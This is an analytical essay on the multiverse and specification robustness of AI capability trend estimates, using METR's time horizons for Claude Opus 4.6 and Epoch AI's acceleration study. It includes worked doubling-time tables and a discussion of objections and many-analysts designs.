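METR published noise-adjusted horizons for several curves, with and without the public tasks, and the percentage by which the adjustment changed each horizon. Reversing those changes gives the unadjusted horizons, completing a multiverse of 16 specifications. The table shows the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 in hours.

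| Success curve | All tasks | All tasks, noise-adjusted | Private tasks | Private tasks, noise-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's usual S-curve | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| S-curve capped at 99.5% | 11.2 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| S-curve with one steepness for all models | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Weibull curve | 11.2 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 5.2 |

METR's published figure of 12 hours is the highest of the 16, and the median is about seven hours. METR can't have chosen its method to get this result, since it settled on the S-curve a year before Opus 4.6 came out. But a reader who saw only the headline figure wouldn't know that all the alternatives in the table are lower. Cotra quotes a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Two of the 16 values fall just below that interval, and the rest are towards its lower end.

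Dropping the public tasks lowers the horizon in every row, by about 25% to 40%. The choice of curve makes a 1.4-fold difference when the analyst uses all the tasks and ignores noise, but less than a 1.2-fold difference after the noise adjustment. An analyst who varied one choice at a time would miss this change in the curve's effect. They would also find that dropping the public tasks cuts the horizon by 40% and adjusting for noise cuts it by 36%, and might conclude that doing both would leave 4.6 hours. The horizon in the table is 5.3 hours because the two changes partly correct for the same thing.

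METR thinks task selection matters more than any analysis choice. It computes its confidence intervals by resampling the tasks, and they often extend by a factor of two in each direction.

### Epoch AI's test of acceleration

METR's note is about how long one model's horizon is. In April 2026, Epoch AI published a wider study of whether AI progress has sped up, which is the source of its finding that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as others. The study used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizons, an index built from maths benchmarks, and an index built from the machine learning benchmark WeirdML.

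Epoch AI prepared the data for each measure in four ways. One kept only models that set a record on release, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave every day a value, either by carrying the current record forward or by drawing a straight line from one record to the next. The straight-line version stops a company from appearing to progress faster just because it releases models more often.

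Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each of the 16 resulting datasets, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date. To compare them, it fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the later data, then added one more observation to the early data and repeated the process. It had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months. Each measure had two datasets made of individual releases, and for these it calculated the errors in two ways. This gave six comparisons per measure and 24 in the whole report.

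For three of the measures, the evidence of acceleration held up however Epoch AI prepared the data. WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI couldn't determine the rate of acceleration precisely, because several upward-bending curves predicted about as well as the best one. To decide which curves were close enough, it left out one observation or one stretch of days at a time and re-ranked them. It kept any curve that beat the best curve overall in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI describes this as an approximation, not a formal test.

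This handles curves better than listing all eight as equals, because a curve that keeps predicting badly is no longer a defensible option. Epoch AI did not vary other choices. For example, it analysed METR's horizons only on a logarithmic scale. The three measures that accelerated also aren't independent, because the maths index shares benchmarks with the ECI.

The result therefore depended on the choice of measure and hardly at all on how the data were prepared. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't concentrated their recent training on such conditions. If that is right, the measures disagree because they track different skills, and averaging them would hide a real difference. It would be more useful for readers to ask which measure is closest to the work they care about.

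### Why doubling times move less than horizons

In a LessWrong post on 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler checked the robustness of METR's chart and found that the treatment of human times affected the time horizons far more than it affected the doubling time.

Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. If the oldest model got the smallest increase and the newest the largest, the newest would gain an extra factor of 1.47/1.28, or 1.15, relative to the oldest, which is a fifth of a doubling. Horizons doubled 11.7 times between GPT-2 and o3, so a fifth of a doubling would change the doubling time over that period by less than 2%. They doubled only 3.6 times between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, so the change there would be about 6%.

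A reply to *How to game the METR plot* points out that many different success curves still give an exponential trend in horizons. A choice that affects only the newest model, such as leaving out the public tasks, changes the doubling time much more than the shape of the curve does, especially when the trend is fitted over a short period.

ErnestScribbler had AI write practically all of the code for the analysis, and published it. The effort of running many specifications is therefore becoming a poor reason to report only one, at least where the data are public. But running more specifications can't make up for missing data. ErnestScribbler had to ask METR for the data needed to check whether more skilled people had set the human completion times for the harder tasks.

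### A six-cell multiverse of the doubling time

A multiverse can be small enough to work out by hand. The one below takes two choices, which model a trend starts from and whether to include METR's public tasks, and estimates the doubling time from only two points:

doubling time = months between releases ÷ log₂(later horizon ÷ earlier horizon).

All the trends end at Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026. METR put its horizon at 719 minutes on all tasks and 431 on the private ones. The possible starting points are GPT-2 (14 February 2019, 2 seconds), GPT-4 (14 March 2023, 4 minutes) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February 2025, 59 minutes). The horizon grew 12.2-fold, or 3.6 doublings, in the 11.4 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, so the doubling time is about 3.2 months.

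| Trend starts at | All tasks | Private tasks only for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.8 months | 6.1 months |
| GPT-4 | 4.6 months | 5.2 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.2 months | 4.0 months |

The longest and shortest doubling times correspond to about 4-fold and 14-fold growth a year. The starting point affects the doubling time more than the choice of tasks does. Moving the start from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet shortens the doubling time by 46% with all tasks and by 35% with the private figure. Dropping the public tasks removes about three quarters of a doubling from the end of the trend, which is 5% of the 14.4 doublings since GPT-2 but 20% of the 3.6 since Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

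#### Checking the inputs

The starting values come from different versions of METR's task suite. The 4 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian report for GPT-4 comes from the newer suite, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes comes from the original. *AI Doubling Rate* lists 2.4 seconds for GPT-2 and 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 on the original suite. Using those values with all tasks would change the doubling times from 5.8 to 5.9 months and from 4.6 to 4.9 months.

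Using the private-task figure only for Opus 4.6 is also a simplification, since a consistent analysis would drop the public tasks for the starting models too. METR found that dropping them usually changes a horizon by 5 to 10%. A 10% change in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon would move the doubling time in the last cell from 4.0 months to 3.8 or 4.2, depending on the direction.

An estimate from two points also leaves out every model in between, and the last point strongly influences the result because it was a record by a wide margin. Even so, the results are reasonable. METR's own fitted lines, which ended before Opus 4.6, gave doubling times of 196 days (6.4 months) from 2019 and 131 days (4.3 months) from 2023. In November, Kinniment and colleagues found 3.6 months on new tasks, which is between the two values in the bottom row.

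The largest omission is measurement error. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet could be anywhere from 1.9 to 4.7 months. That range is wider than the gap between the two cells in the same row. A multiverse should therefore show the interval for each specification as well as its central estimate.

#### Testing for a speed-up

The three trends in the table overlap, so we have to split the period into separate stretches to see directly whether progress sped up. Horizons doubled every 7.1 months from GPT-2 to GPT-4, every 6.0 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and every 3.2 or 4.0 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6.

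If the 6.0-month doubling time had continued through the last stretch, Opus 4.6 would have a horizon of 3.6 hours. All 16 values in the earlier table are higher than that, as is the bottom of METR's interval. The trend therefore sped up under every choice considered here, but the size of the speed-up varies. The lowest of the 16 values gives a doubling time of 4.8 months for the last stretch, which is 1.3 times as fast as the previous pace, while METR's headline figure gives 1.9 times.

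### What a full multiverse would cross

A proper analysis would use all the models and vary many more choices. The table gives a reasonable list of choices to vary when estimating how fast METR's 50% horizon has been doubling.

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Task suite | Version 1.0, version 1.1 | 2 |
| Public tasks | Keep, drop | 2 |
| Human times | METR's, failed attempts counted, capped at eight hours | 3 |
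| Success curve | Separate steepness for each model, shared steepness, shared spline | 3 |
| Frontier rule | Record-setting models, main numbered releases, every model | 3 |
| Start date | 2019, 2023, 2024 | 3 |
| Fitting method | Least squares, Theil–Sen | 2 |

Combining the options gives 648 specifications. The expensive part, running the AI models on the tasks, is already done, so each specification needs only a new calculation.

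Changing the human times or the success curve changes the horizons, which can change which models set records, so the analyst has to reapply the frontier rule after each change. METR measured Opus 4.6 only on version 1.1 of the task suite, so a fair comparison between versions has to stop at Opus 4.5 in both.

The table excludes the 80% horizon because it measures a different quantity from the 50% horizon. Combining them would widen the spread of results without reflecting greater uncertainty about either. An analyst interested in both should run the 648 specifications once for each horizon and report the results separately.

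A forecast would also require choosing a curve family. That choice would probably affect the result more than any other, because Moss found four curve shapes that fit METR's data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Where the options form a continuum, as with the constants of a scaling law, the analyst can't list them all and would need something like Mlodozeniec and Frei's bounds on every near-best fit.

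The results would be easiest to read as a specification curve of all 648 doubling times, with a table showing how much each choice changes the doubling time on average when the others stay fixed. The claim that horizons double faster than every seven months might hold across the whole curve, while the claim that they double faster than every four months might hold only for certain start dates.

### Objections

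The most common worry is that a multiverse gives bad analyses the same standing as good ones. Steegen et al. accept that some options are better than others, and say that if one is clearly the most appropriate, variation across the alternatives is uninformative. It can be difficult to decide when this applies, but a fair test for METR's data is how well each fit predicts results on tasks it hasn't seen. METR found that a shared steepness predicted best, and Nguyen and Fithian also found that it predicted better than METR's usual curve. Keeping only the shared-steepness row of the 16-cell table narrows Opus 4.6's range from 5.2–12 hours to 5.6–8.4 hours.

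An analyst can skew a multiverse analysis through the choice of specifications. Including ones with known mistakes, such as METR's old regularisation, would make a solid result look fragile. Adding dozens of near-copies of one favourable specification would hide a result's fragility. Short et al. (2026), in a recent guide to the method, observe that researchers can often defend their choices but rarely have a strong theoretical reason for them, so there is plenty of room to disagree about which specifications to include.

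The list of options can also leave out one that matters. METR had tried flexible spline curves and found they predicted no better than S-curves with a shared steepness. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because METR fitted a separate spline for each AI. When Nguyen and Fithian used one spline for all the AIs, it predicted better on every measure. A multiverse whose only options were "spline" and "S-curve" could easily have ruled out splines.

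#### Counting cells

Another objection is that nobody agrees how to weight the specifications. The share that show a speed-up depends on how the analyst divided up the options, so a share of 80% doesn't mean a speed-up is 80% likely. In the six-cell table, three doubling times are under five months. Adding o3, with its 110-minute horizon, as a fourth starting point gives two more values, 3.6 and 4.9 months, which raises the share to five out of eight, although the evidence about the pace of progress hasn't changed.

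Steegen et al. suggest that the average p-value across specifications is a reasonable summary when all the options seem equally plausible. This is the p-value a researcher would expect from picking a specification at random, so it suits an arbitrary choice but not a start date that somebody has good reasons to prefer. The analyst can instead publish the whole grid, so that a reader who thinks GPT-2 is irrelevant can ignore its row. An analyst who wants a single number can register the weights and the rule for reaching a verdict in advance. The registration for a doubling of progress, for example, could have listed several reference periods and required the answer to hold in most of them.

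#### Errors in the shared data

The strongest objection is that every specification could share the same errors. All 648 would use METR's tasks, and for nearly a third of the tasks in the current suite, the recorded human time is an estimate. If those estimates have a bias that grows with task length, every doubling time in the table could be too short, and the specifications would still agree.

Adding other benchmarks doesn't necessarily show that a trend is robust. A commenter on Transformer, a news site about AI, argues that the agreement between benchmarks in METR's comparison of horizons across domains is no evidence for the robustness of METR's trend. Many of those benchmarks, the commenter says, also rely on guessed human times, their tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and AI companies train heavily for all of them. This goes a little too far, because the benchmarks use different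 questions and different people, so they protect against mistakes specific to METR's suite, though not against a bias towards tasks that a computer can check.

A multiverse analysis can still show where better data would help most. The noise adjustment lowered METR's usual estimate for Opus 4.6 by more than a third, so timing more people on the longest tasks would probably narrow the model's range more than fitting another dozen curves would. Steegen et al. also recommended better data for the badly worded relationship question.

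### Giving several teams the same data

A multiverse analysis covers only the choices its analyst thought of. Another way to measure the effect of researcher degrees of freedom is to give many independent teams the same data and question and compare their answers.

In the best-known example, *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), 29 teams analyzed the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89, a slight effect in the opposite direction, to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Their expertise and earlier beliefs about the answer explained little of the variation in their estimates.

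Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) ran a larger version in which 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The organisers recorded every decision they could identify in each team's work, but those decisions left more than 95% of the variation in the results unexplained. A table of seven choices may therefore be incomplete, since small decisions that nobody records, such as how to treat a missing value, may together affect the results more than the ones people argue about.

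A multiverse varies one choice while holding the others fixed, so it can show which choice matters. Independent teams make many choices at once, so their results are harder to explain, but they reveal options that a single analyst would have missed. They also give some idea of how often people choose each option, which a multiverse can't do.

METR's chart has had something like an informal version of this. METR's own staff, Nguyen and Fithian, Moss, Ge and colleagues, Lewis and ErnestScribbler have all reanalysed its data. They mostly agree that horizons have grown exponentially so far, but disagree about individual horizons and what comes next. However, they chose different questions, had usually read each other's work, and often started because they suspected a particular flaw. Anyone who reran the analysis and found nothing interesting would have had little reason to publish.

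A formal version for AI trends would be fairly easy to organise. METR could give each team the results of every attempt at every task, the human times and the release dates, and ask by what factor the doubling time changed after 1 January 2024. Each team would submit its estimate, interval and code before seeing anyone else's. Because the teams would already know the published chart, the organisers could include a few simulated datasets with the models' names removed and known changes of pace built in. These would show how reliably each team's method detects speed-ups and how often it reports false ones.
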